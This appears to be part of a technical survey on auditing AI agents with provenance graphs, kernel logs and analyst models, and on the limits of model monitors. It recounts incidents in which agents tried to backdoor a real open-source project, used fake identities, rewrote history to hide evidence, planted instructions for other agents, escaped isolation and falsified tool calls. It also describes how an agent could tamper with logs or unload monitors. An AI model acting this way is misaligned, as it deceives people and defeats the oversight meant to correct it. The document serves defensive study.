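Most of the language models in these tests were probably trained on text about the E3 attacks, which have been public since 2018. This could inflate their scores on CADETS without making them better at detecting new attacks.

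Aly and colleagues argue that memorization doesn't explain their results, because Llama 3 8B recovered nearly as many indicators as GPT-4o-mini despite its small size. The argument has some force, since small models generally remember less of their training data. But a model only has to recognize a few strange names in a log, not recite the attack from memory, and even a small model could learn those names if they appeared often enough in its training data.

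Results with newer models are another reason to doubt that memorization explains most of the accuracy. OCR-APT did worse with DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o-mini, even though the newer models' training data could include more about CADETS. This is only weak evidence because the reruns differed in other ways. SherAgent's success on a company's private alerts is more convincing, since published accounts of the DARPA attacks could not have supplied those answers.

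Several tests could help settle the question:

- **Rename the attack.** Replace `vUgefal` and the attackers' addresses with new ones throughout the log, but leave meaningful names such as `/tmp` and `sshd` alone. A large fall in the score would suggest that the model had recognized the old names.
- **Swap the names.** Give the name `vUgefal` to a harmless program. A model that relies on memory would be more likely to call it malicious than the same program under another random name.
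- **Withhold the log.** Ask the model to list the indicators from the CADETS attack without any evidence. A correct answer would prove that it remembers them, but a wrong answer wouldn't rule out recognition.
- **Stage a new attack.** Record one after the model's training data ends and keep the official account private until the test is over.

The new attack would require the most resources but would be the most convincing test, because it wouldn't depend on guessing which clues the model had memorized. The renaming test would need many attacks to be useful. Even if every indicator were independent, at least six would have to change from found to missed, and none from missed to found, for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

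### Stronger models and newer tests

Most of the results above come from cheap or older language models, and none come from the strongest models of late 2026, partly because of cost. With a model priced at $5 per million input tokens, ANCHOR's selection for a day of CADETS logs would cost over $22 instead of $0.67.

A stronger model would probably help most where the evidence is available but the model misuses it. In the ProvAgent team's rerun of OCR-APT on THEIA, the detector found nine of 17 indicators, but the final report with GPT-5.2 contained four. A stronger model might have kept all nine. It could also make fewer mistakes about attack stages, which ANCHOR got wrong for over 40% of the indicators it recovered.

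In a fixed procedure, though, even a stronger model would depend on what the detector selects. A useful experiment would test the same strong model twice, once with ANCHOR's fragments and once with free access to the database.

Benchmarks increasingly test this kind of searching. ExCyTIn-Bench, from researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, gives a model a database of security logs from simulated attacks and a set of questions about them. To find each answer, the model has to write its own queries and combine evidence from several tables. This is closer to an investigation than labelling a prepared piece of a graph, but the questions specify what to look for. A model that answers them well could still describe a routine FreeBSD backup as an attack when it has to write a report without such guidance.

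## Recording what an AI agent did on a computer

In the attacks described so far, an analyst could learn a lot from a program's unusual behavior. This works less well when the activity comes from an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and use the internet. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might open a shell, download a library from an unfamiliar site, write a new script and run it. These events would suggest a break-in on a web server, but they are ordinary work for a coding agent.

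For example, ANCHOR would give the highest possible rarity score to running `/tmp/vUgefal`, but also to running any test script that a coding agent had just written.

The same events can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. An agent that publishes a website and an agent that steals data may both read a file of passwords and connect to an outside server. To tell them apart, an analyst has to compare the events with what the user asked the agent to do.

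### How AgentSight joins instructions and events

A coding agent usually runs on the user's computer, while its language model runs on a remote server. The agent sends the model the task and the results so far, and the model replies with the next command. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither this conversation nor the kernel's record of events is enough by itself. Suppose an agent that is reorganizing some code reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them by inserting a backdoor. A log of the agent's tools might show that it ran a script successfully, and the kernel's log might show that a shell wrote to a file, but neither would show that the agent had abandoned its task.

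AgentSight records both sides using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe:

1. It attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in common libraries such as OpenSSL. This lets it copy the agent's messages to the model and the model's replies as readable text.
2. It records kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection.
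3. It follows every process that the agent starts, and every process that those start in turn. It discards events from the rest of the machine.
4. It matches the model's replies to kernel events using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and whether a filename, web address or command from the reply appears in the event.
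5. A second language model reads the combined record as a security analyst would, explains anything suspicious and gives a confidence score.

Timing is weak evidence because an agent that runs several commands at once can produce unrelated events within the same half second. A script may also run for minutes, so most of its events fall outside that window, and often only the process tree links them to the agent. Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues "definitively establish causal relationships", but they don't report how often the matches were correct.

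The process tree can also miss actions that the agent arranges for later. If an agent adds a job to the computer's scheduler, the scheduler starts the job, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each exchange with the model a label inside the kernel. The label passes to processes and threads and attaches to the files and network sockets they use. In the paper's case studies, AgentLoupe traced such attacks back to the exchange that started them, with an average overhead below 8%. These labels could have the same problem as the rules that mark files as untrusted, because a busy process that picks up one label might pass it to everything it writes.

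### AgentSight's tests

AgentSight slowed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by an average of 2.9% across three tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with and without AgentSight, which added 3.4% to the time needed to study a code repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling a program. They don't report what the second model's analysis cost.

The paper also describes three case studies. In the first, an agent had to download and build a C program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt instructing the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts, and send it to an outside server as if this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave a high-confidence attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

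The other two case studies concern wasted effort. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, six coding agents worked on one repository and produced 3,153 merged events. The record showed that some agents were waiting for others to release locked files, and the analysis suggested dividing the work more clearly.

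The attack on the C program shows what the user's instructions add, because building a program gives an agent no reason to send away a list of accounts. But this was only one attack, and the mismatch between the request and the action was obvious. Zheng and colleagues report no false alarm rate, and ordinary builds often download and run unfamiliar scripts. A fairer test would include many such builds and count how often the second model classified them as attacks.

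### Records that the agent could change

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) records activity from inside the agent instead. Its Python package wraps the agent's methods, the functions through which the agent's program acts. For each call, it logs the start and end times and a summary of the result or error. It also logs any marked section of reasoning in the model's reply. It can also record the agent's web requests and database queries by modifying the standard Python libraries that make them.

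This shows the agent's plan more clearly than kernel events do, and AgentTrace doesn't have to infer from timing which method call belongs to which step. But AlSayyad and colleagues don't report measuring its overhead or testing it on an attack.

AgentTrace is also easier for the audited agent to interfere with. Code that runs in the same Python process could remove the wrappers. A shell command runs outside that process, so AgentTrace might record that the agent used its shell tool but miss the files that the command opened. It also lets the agent continue if logging fails, which is sensible for a debugging tool but means that an agent that broke the logger could keep working unobserved.

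The table compares the records that an analyst might have.

| Record | What the audited agent could do to it |
|---|---|
| Kernel events | Choose the names and commands that appear in them; stop or alter the recording if it has root privileges |
| Model traffic captured by AgentSight | Avoid capture by using a program with its own encryption code |
| AgentTrace's log | Remove the wrappers, or edit the local log file if it has permission |
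| The model's written reasoning | Write anything, since the model is the author |
| The user's instructions | Nothing, if the company keeps a copy out of the agent's reach |

Zheng and colleagues call AgentSight's observation points "tamper-proof", which is too strong, because an agent with root privileges could normally unload the eBPF programs. The approach is much safer when the agent runs as an ordinary user, but people sometimes give coding agents root access so they can install software.

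Like Kairos, provenance systems generally rely on the assumption that the kernel and the audit software are uncompromised. Kimm, Mishra and Sekar make the same assumption in *Minding the Gap* and point out that an attacker who controls the kernel can falsify every record made on that machine. A company can reduce the risk by sending each event to another computer immediately, so that an agent that later gains root access can't erase the records of what it did before. But *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of recording systems for agents, found no system whose description showed that its records were tamper-evident, meaning that any later change could be detected.

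### A credentials file and a connection

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to upload a finished website to the company's storage account at Amazon. The combined record might include these invented lines:

```
14:02:10.10  agent   RECEIVE  model's reply: run "python upload.py"
14:02:10.31  agent   START    python upload.py
14:02:10.42  python  OPEN     /home/dev/.aws/credentials
14:02:10.65  python  CONNECT  203.0.113.20, port 443
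```

The credentials file holds the keys to the storage account. Neither this file nor the address appears in the model's reply, and the connection came 550 milliseconds after the reply, just outside AgentSight's longest time window. The process tree still links the connection to the agent, because the agent started the Python process.

| Question | Provenance graph | User's instructions |
|---|---|---|
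| Did the agent's script open the credentials file? | Yes | – |
| Did it connect to an outside address afterwards? | Yes | – |
| Did it have a reason to use the credentials? | Unknown | Yes, to upload the website |
| Was this the right address? | Gives only the address | Specify Amazon, so someone can check who owns the address |
| Did the script send the keys themselves? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did hidden instructions influence the agent? | Unknown | Unknown |

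If the developer had asked only for a spelling correction, the graph would be identical but the activity would be much more suspicious. Even then, the graph wouldn't prove theft, because the script might have been part of an automatic publishing process that runs after every correction.

The most important missing evidence is the contents of the connection. Programs that use Amazon's storage normally sign their requests with the secret key without sending the key, so a legitimate upload and a theft would differ mainly in what the script sent and where. AgentSight's paper describes decrypting the agent's conversation with its model, but not the traffic of every script the agent runs.

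An analyst could learn more by tracing `upload.py` backward. If the agent wrote the script, the model's earlier replies should contain its text. If the script was already in the repository, the analyst would have to read it and find out who added it. The conversation might also show whether the agent visited a web page with hidden instructions.

### Gaps in an honest log

A provenance graph can be faulty even when the kernel has not been compromised. Kimm and colleagues examined the E5 data from TRACE, which they considered the most complete of the DARPA recordings they had seen. The data contain references to 158,850 files and 11,600 processes but no records identifying them. More than 75% of the files in the data have no recorded operation, such as a read or write.

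About 90% of the files without operations are pipes, which carry the output of one program to another. Coding agents use pipes constantly. An agent could run a command in which one program reads the credentials file and pipes the contents to a second program, which sends them to a server. If the log gives the two ends of the pipe different names, the graph shows one program reading the file and another making a connection, but not that data passed between them.

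Other faults add false links to the graph. If one user's program writes to a terminal and another user's program later reads from one with the same name, the graph may show data passing between them. Kimm and colleagues found about four billion possible paths through terminals and similar devices in the E5 data. Two agents that used the same terminal at different times could appear to be working together.

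Events can also appear in the wrong order, because each processor core has its own clock and the clocks can differ by a hundred nanoseconds or more. This difference is too small to reverse the file opening and the connection in the example above, which are 230 milliseconds apart, but the log can show a new process acting on one core before its parent creates it on another. Software that reads the events in order may then lose the link between parent and child, so an agent's script could end up with no recorded parent.

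Kimm and colleagues built a system called Improv to repair these faults as the recording takes place. It adds three things to an existing recorder, eAudit:

- When an event refers to an unknown process or file, Improv looks it up in the running operating system.
- It gives each file, pipe or socket a fixed identifier based on the kernel's own records, so both ends of a pipe match.
- It numbers events from a single counter shared by all the cores, so it doesn't have to rely on their clocks.

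In three benchmark programs, eAudit left between 61% and 64% of processes unidentified, mostly because they had started before recording began. About 2.2 million of 62.7 million events were out of order. Improv identified all the processes, corrected the order of every event and left five files or other objects unidentified. With Improv, the programs ran 17.4% slower than without recording, compared with 16.6% for eAudit alone.

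These results count the gaps that Improv filled, but Kimm and colleagues don't report checking the recovered names against an independent record. Improv also has trouble with objects that disappear before it can look them up, and coding agents create many temporary files. An analyst should therefore be cautious about concluding that an agent did not read a file just because the graph contains no read event for it.

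### Text that the audited agent wrote

Like a human attacker, an audited agent chooses its own filenames and command lines. It also writes scripts and comments, so an accurate log can contain false statements, such as a comment that describes an upload of stolen data as an approved backup.

The problem is greater for AgentSight because its second model also reads the messages between the agent and the agent's model. In the test with `/etc/passwd`, those messages probably included the hidden prompt that had misled the agent. The second model recognized the attack, but a prompt written to influence both models might have worked better.

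One defence is to treat everything in the log as data. The software can put log text in clearly labelled fields, tell the model that nothing in those fields is an instruction, and accept answers only in a fixed format, such as a list of event identifiers. This limits what an instruction planted in the log can achieve, but the model still has to read the instruction and may follow it.

For SherAgent, Li and colleagues suggest removing text that has no effect. This is easy for comments, but a command may need its filenames. The software could replace each filename with a neutral label, such as `file_17`, and use the same label throughout the log, but the model would then lose information it needs, such as whether a file holds credentials. As a compromise, the model could judge the events both with and without the original names, and a person could examine cases where the answers differ.

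The strongest defence is to check the agent's text against other events. If a comment describes a local backup but the process connects to an outside address, the agent can't remove the contradiction by rewording the comment. This works for claims about actions on the machine, but a claim that the user approved an upload has to be checked against a copy of the user's instructions that the agent can't edit.

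### The AI Security Institute's investigation

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how investigators use such records. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well agents could break into simulated company networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the attempt failed.

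On 28 July, network monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching these tests as they ran.

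AISI then used the transcripts to reconstruct what had happened. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines a transcript as a log of the task instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. AISI combined automated scans of the transcripts with expert review and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

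GitHub's public pages were less reliable because the agent had changed them. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that after a public warning about its code, the agent denied the accusation, rewrote the project branch's history to remove the evidence, and then used a second account to vouch for the code. A reader might have taken the two accounts for different people. Willison (2026) reproduces an extract from AISI's technical report in which the agent plans to delay the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent feedback".

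The agent also wrote text for other AI systems to read. It hid instructions in a GitHub bug report for coding agents that might process it, and left a fake message telling the next agent that its code had been approved. An analyst model that read this text as evidence would have encountered the same false claims.

A provenance graph of the test machine would have added little about the pull request. It could have shown which process started Tor and when, but the visits to GitHub would have appeared only as encrypted connections to a site the agent was allowed to use. The graph would also not have shown links between runs. The Hacker News reports that one agent published an access token, a kind of password, and agents in three other runs found and used it. Because the token passed through GitHub, investigators needed the transcripts or GitHub's records to connect the runs.

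AISI couldn't establish what the agent believed because it had only summaries of the model's reasoning. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model writing the summaries apparently refused to summarize one passage. The remaining summaries give conflicting evidence. At one point the agent rejected a different attack because it could cause real harm, but shortly before opening the pull request it concluded that GitHub was probably real.

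Investigators can also use the transcripts to restart the model from a point in the original run and see what it does. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one such point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unrelated to the test did not make it attack less often, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. Investigators can learn more about why the attack happened from these replays than from a list of events, but a replay can't prove what the model believed the first time.

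In its reasoning, the model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. AISI warns that such mistakes can make harmful actions look harmless to a monitor that relies on the reasoning. Anthropic describes a similar problem in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was on the real internet. A monitor could catch such contradictions by comparing the model's statements with its network connections.

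AISI now plans to have a second model review each action before the agent carries it out. It acknowledges that this is difficult in hacking tests, where permitted and forbidden actions look alike. The July test's instructions would have given the reviewing model limited guidance, because they didn't specifically forbid the agent to use the open internet for its attack or to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits.

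## Whether an untrusted model can audit another model

The papers on provenance graphs described so far assume that the analyst model is honest. ANCHOR includes its own software, the recorder and the operating system in the trusted computing base, and assumes that nobody manipulates the language-model service. AgentSight comes closer to the problem because it uses a second model to read an AI agent's activity, but the paper doesn't test whether that model is trustworthy. It also doesn't name the model, which could be the same one the agent uses.

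A company looking for human intruders can reasonably assume that the model analyzing its provenance graphs is honest. That assumption is harder to defend when the audited agent is also a language model, perhaps with the same training and the same faults.

### Three ways an audit can fail

An analyst model could wrongly clear an agent because of an ordinary error, such as overlooking one event among thousands. It could also share the agent's error. If the agent mistook a real server for part of a test, a similar model might read the same evidence and agree. The analyst could also deliberately misreport what it found.

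The resulting reports might look identical, but the failures need different checks. Ordinary errors are spread over many cases, so a random sample will show roughly how common they are. Shared errors cluster in the kinds of cases that both models misunderstand. A model that deliberately misreports might do so only once, in the case that matters most.

Investigators faced all three possibilities after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI that summer studying the agents' actions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.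 They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest dataset were its own.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the problems with this arrangement. Sol made ordinary errors, such as missing a large amount of data while preparing a figure and inventing differences between two datasets. The investigators didn't notice some of its errors for a while and expect that others remain.

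Sol also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the case, it made the audit worse by suggesting that the first account may have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

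It is unclear whether Sol was lenient because the agents resembled it or because it accepts whatever account it reads. Giving the same transcripts to a model from another company would have helped distinguish these explanations. The investigators found no specific case of Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

### What software can check

Some claims in an audit don't require trust in the model that made them. The table again uses the example of the coding agent that ran `upload.py` to publish a website.

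| Claim in the audit | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The script opened the credentials file. | Look up the cited event | The reason for opening it |
| It opened the file before connecting to 203.0.113.20. | Compare the order of the two events | Whether one led to the other |
| Data could have passed from the file to that address. | Search for a chain of events with increasing times | Whether any data did pass |
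| The script needed the credentials for the upload. | Ask a person or another model to compare the events with the user's instructions | The second judgment |
| The agent did nothing else of concern. | Search the events that the audit leaves out | Anything that this search also misses |

Ordinary software can check the first three claims. These checks are stricter than OCR-APT's filter, which only confirms that a name exists, but an audit can pass all of them and still be badly misleading.

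Suppose the agent uploaded the website to Amazon and then sent a copy of the credentials to another address, 198.51.100.7, producing 3,000 events in total. The analyst model cites 12 events, all from the upload, and concludes that the agent did its job. Those 12 events are real and in the right order, but the events that record the theft are among the other 2,988.

Software can make this kind of omission easier to spot by listing every outside address and sensitive file in the graph and requiring the model to explain each one. The 3,000 events might involve only four outside addresses, and an audit that ignored 198.51.100.7 would then be visibly incomplete. However, someone has to decide in advance what belongs on the list, and the model could still give a false explanation for the address.

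An untrusted model's warnings are much more useful than its assurances. A warning points to particular events, which a person can often check in minutes, whereas checking an assurance properly means repeating the audit of everything the agent did.

The best argument for using an untrusted model as an auditor is that it can read the cases that a company's staff don't have time for. If they examine ten cases a day and the model reads the rest, it can only add to what they find, provided that the company doesn't drop another check because of it. The METR investigators concluded that they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Models can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way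 users respond.

Read-only access limits the harm a bad analyst can do. If the analyst can't change the log, close alerts or contact the audited agent, it can mislead people only through its report. It could still waste their time with false alarms, but they would soon notice.

### Shared mistakes

Using a different model as the analyst helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

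Models from the same developer had more errors in common. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If an organization chooses two of the best available models for its agent and its analyst, their errors may therefore be less independent than it expects.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

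According to the benchmark, polling models doesn't make them more reliable, because no voting rule can identify which one is right. But in an audit, a person can check a warning against the log, so a company could investigate whenever any model flagged a case, instead of waiting for a majority. This would produce more false alarms. If 15 models each wrongly and independently flagged 5% of harmless cases, together they would flag 54% of them, so using two or three models would be more practical.

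A model's confidence may not reveal shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both generally gave it with high confidence. The sample is too small to establish how common this is.

These studies use exam questions, so their percentages don't transfer to system logs. The nearest evidence comes from Anand and colleagues, who found that five leading models all tended to flag too much. If models also do this when they audit agents, they would waste people's time but miss fewer forbidden actions. Sol's charitable accounts of the Hugging Face attack suggest the opposite tendency, perhaps because Sol was reading the agents' own explanations. A provenance graph has fewer such explanations,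 but nobody seems to have measured whether this makes an analyst model stricter.

### Whether models favour their own work

A more specific worry is that a model will be lenient towards its own actions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated

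D = (average rank from the other seven models) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

First place has rank 1, so a positive D means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. D averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. In simulated conversations with patients, D averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

This bias may come from repeated errors rather than favouritism. A model that has learned a wrong dose will give it in its answer and later approve it, whether or not it recognizes the answer as its own. Revealing the authors' names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

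Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate a model's favouritism towards its own answers from poor judgement. They took questions on which a model had given a worse answer than a rival and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer anyway. They then replaced its answer with a similarly bad one from a third model. If the preference stayed the same, the model was probably poor at judging that question. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the probability that it voted for its own worse answer was 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points higher than for similar answers from other models. Across the experiments, uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

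The remaining 10% is probably not all noise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models also had to guess which outputs they had written, and the bias was stronger for outputs they recognized. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models, and newer ones may be better at recognizing their own work.

The cause matters in an audit because it determines the remedy. Removing signs of authorship might reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken belief that the agent and the analyst share.

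Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to auditing in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. Sometimes a model rated an action it had just taken in the same conversation, and sometimes it saw the action in a new conversation.

Models often rated their own code more leniently in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one. The AUC-ROC for telling working code from faulty code was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its code in its next reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the project when it rated the code in the original conversation. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce this leniency.

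Starting a new conversation largely avoids this problem, and telling the model that it wrote the code made little difference. An analyst model that receives a provenance graph would normally start in a new conversation. A company could still create the problem by asking its coding agent to review its own log at the end of a task, which is cheaper because the model has already processed the conversation.

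None of these studies tests self-preference on provenance graphs. Kernel events contain little of a model's writing style, which might make it harder for a model to recognize its own work. But the commands, filenames and scripts in the log still come from the agent.

One way to find out would be to have two models do the same tasks, some of which include a forbidden action, and record provenance graphs of their work. Each model would then audit both sets of graphs. If each missed more of its own forbidden actions than the other model did when auditing the same graphs, that would be good evidence of self-preference or shared error. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from 90% would take about 200 forbidden actions from each model.

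### What human spot checks can find

People can check a sample of a model's audits, but they can learn little about rare failures from a small sample. Li and colleagues provide realistic numbers for such a check. Analysts checked 980 of the 53,849 alerts that SherAgent had investigated, and judged its investigation successful in more than 96% of the cases they checked. The following calculation assumes a better result than this.

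Suppose the analysts had found no missed attacks in the 980 cases. If the true rate of missed attacks is p, the chance of this result is about (1 − p)⁹⁸⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.3%, the usual upper limit for a result of zero. So even with no missed attacks in the sample, about 165 could have been missed across all 53,849 alerts.

The chance of finding one particular hidden attack is much lower, at 1.8% (980/53,849), assuming the analyst recognizes the attack if it is in the sample.

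| Missed attacks among the 53,849 alerts | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 38 | 50% |
| 165 | 95% |

The analysts would need to check about 51,000 alerts for a 95% chance of including a single hidden attack. This would take almost as long as doing all the work without the model.

Random checks work well for measuring ordinary errors but are poor at catching a single deliberate omission. They are also much weaker if the person checking reads only the model's report, because they have to start from the log to notice an omission.

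A company can improve its chances by concentrating on the most dangerous alerts. If 500 of the alerts involved passwords or the monitoring software, analysts could check all of those and spread the other 480 checks over the remaining alerts. The chance of checking any other alert would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%, which seems worthwhile.

Later events can also expose a bad investigation. Li and colleagues studied more than 10,000 serious alerts, many chosen because the company's earlier tool had handled them poorly. About 40% kept recurring, in some cases for more than a week, which suggests nobody had found how the attacker got in. A company could automatically reopen any case a model had closed if the same alert returned. This would work for persistent malware, but not for an agent that copied a password once and stopped.

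### Detectors, second models and test cases

Human sampling is only one possible check. The table compares it with three others.

| Check | Ordinary errors | Errors shared with the agent | Deliberate misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detector | Catches those its rules cover | Catches those its rules cover | Works if the analyst can't silence it |
| Second model with different training | Catches many | Catches some | Helps if the second model is honest |
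| Human sampling | Measures how common they are | Finds them if they are common | Will probably miss a rare case |
| Known test cases | Measure the miss rate on similar cases | Help if they include the analyst's own kind of mistakes | Show little if the analyst recognizes the test |

Simple detectors can't be persuaded by excuses, although they look crude beside a language model. For example, a rule could raise an alert whenever an agent's process reads a credentials file and then connects to an address that isn't on an approved list. But the rule would miss harmful actions on approved sites, as in the AISI incident, where the agent was allowed to use GitHub.

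Test cases directly measure how often an analyst model misses something. If staff inserted 60 known forbidden actions into the logs and the model found them all, its miss rate on similar actions would probably be below 5%. The result would be weaker evidence about actions that nobody had thought to include.

Khullar and colleagues found that models often showed little or no leniency toward another model's actions. In one test, a model's AUC-ROC stayed at 0.99 on another model's code, even in the formats that had lowered it on the model's own code. A company that tested its analyst only on prepared examples could therefore overestimate how well the analyst would judge its own actions.

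Models may also recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a case in which models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in the test. Tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

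Real use can still reveal failures that no test covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after its staff encountered new kinds of failure. The company turned these failures into new tests and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions during a task.

### How laboratories use model monitors

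AI companies already use language models to watch their own agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. OpenAI combines monitoring with other safeguards, such as isolating models from the internet during training, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

OpenAI explained the monitoring system on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describe four stages:

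1. **Probes.** Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A random 5% of the activity they don't flag also goes to the next stage. The most sensitive activity skips the probes and goes there directly.
2. **Review.** A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. **Investigation.** If the reviewer is suspicious, another agent reads the full history. It can also run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
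4. **Comparison with other records.** For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs and other machine records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The last stage is the closest to auditing an agent with a provenance graph. It matters because a transcript can be wrong. METR estimates that agents falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, with all the falsified calls in small experiments. A separate record of what the machine did could show where a transcript differs from it.

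OpenAI tested its current monitors by replaying the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, with no published independent check. OpenAI also knew what kind of attack to prepare for. A real escape in September is better evidence. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

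Even a good monitor can't catch problems in activity it doesn't cover. The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations that OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover. *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (Diario TI, 2026) reports that outside reviewers later found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Except in OpenAI's most advanced training runs, alerts reached the responsible staff only during working hours.

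Anthropic uses weaker models to monitor stronger ones, according to Diario TI's account of the company's August 2026 risk report. A weaker model may be less able to deceive subtly, but it will probably make more ordinary errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks correct answers wrong when it can't answer the question itself. A weak monitor might similarly flag harmless work that it can't interpret, or miss the danger in a complicated action.

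Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, so a harmful run there had a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. This traffic included incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

These accounts show that companies find model monitors useful enough to run at large scale. They give examples of what the monitors caught, but not the share of forbidden actions the monitors missed. The monitors also depend heavily on reading the agents' reasoning, which the companies consider a fragile source of evidence. None of the accounts reports how accurately a model audits an agent from kernel events alone.

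### Conditions for using an untrusted analyst

A company could reasonably use an untrusted model to look for problems that its other checks would miss. It should not treat a clean report from that model as proof that an agent behaved well. For the agent that publishes a website, a sensible arrangement might work as follows:

1. The recorder sends the kernel events and the user's instructions to a separate machine, where neither the agent nor the analyst model can change them.
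2. A simple detector checks the agent's connections against a list of approved addresses and sends its alerts straight to a person. The analyst model can't close them.
3. The analyst model reads the graph in a new conversation and has no way to contact the agent. If possible, it comes from a different company than the agent's model.
4. It cites an event for every factual claim and explains every outside address and sensitive file.
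5. Software checks the citations and lists anything the model failed to explain.
6. People investigate the warnings. They also check a sample of the cases the model cleared, starting from the log.
7. Staff regularly add test cases, including forbidden actions by the same model that does the auditing.
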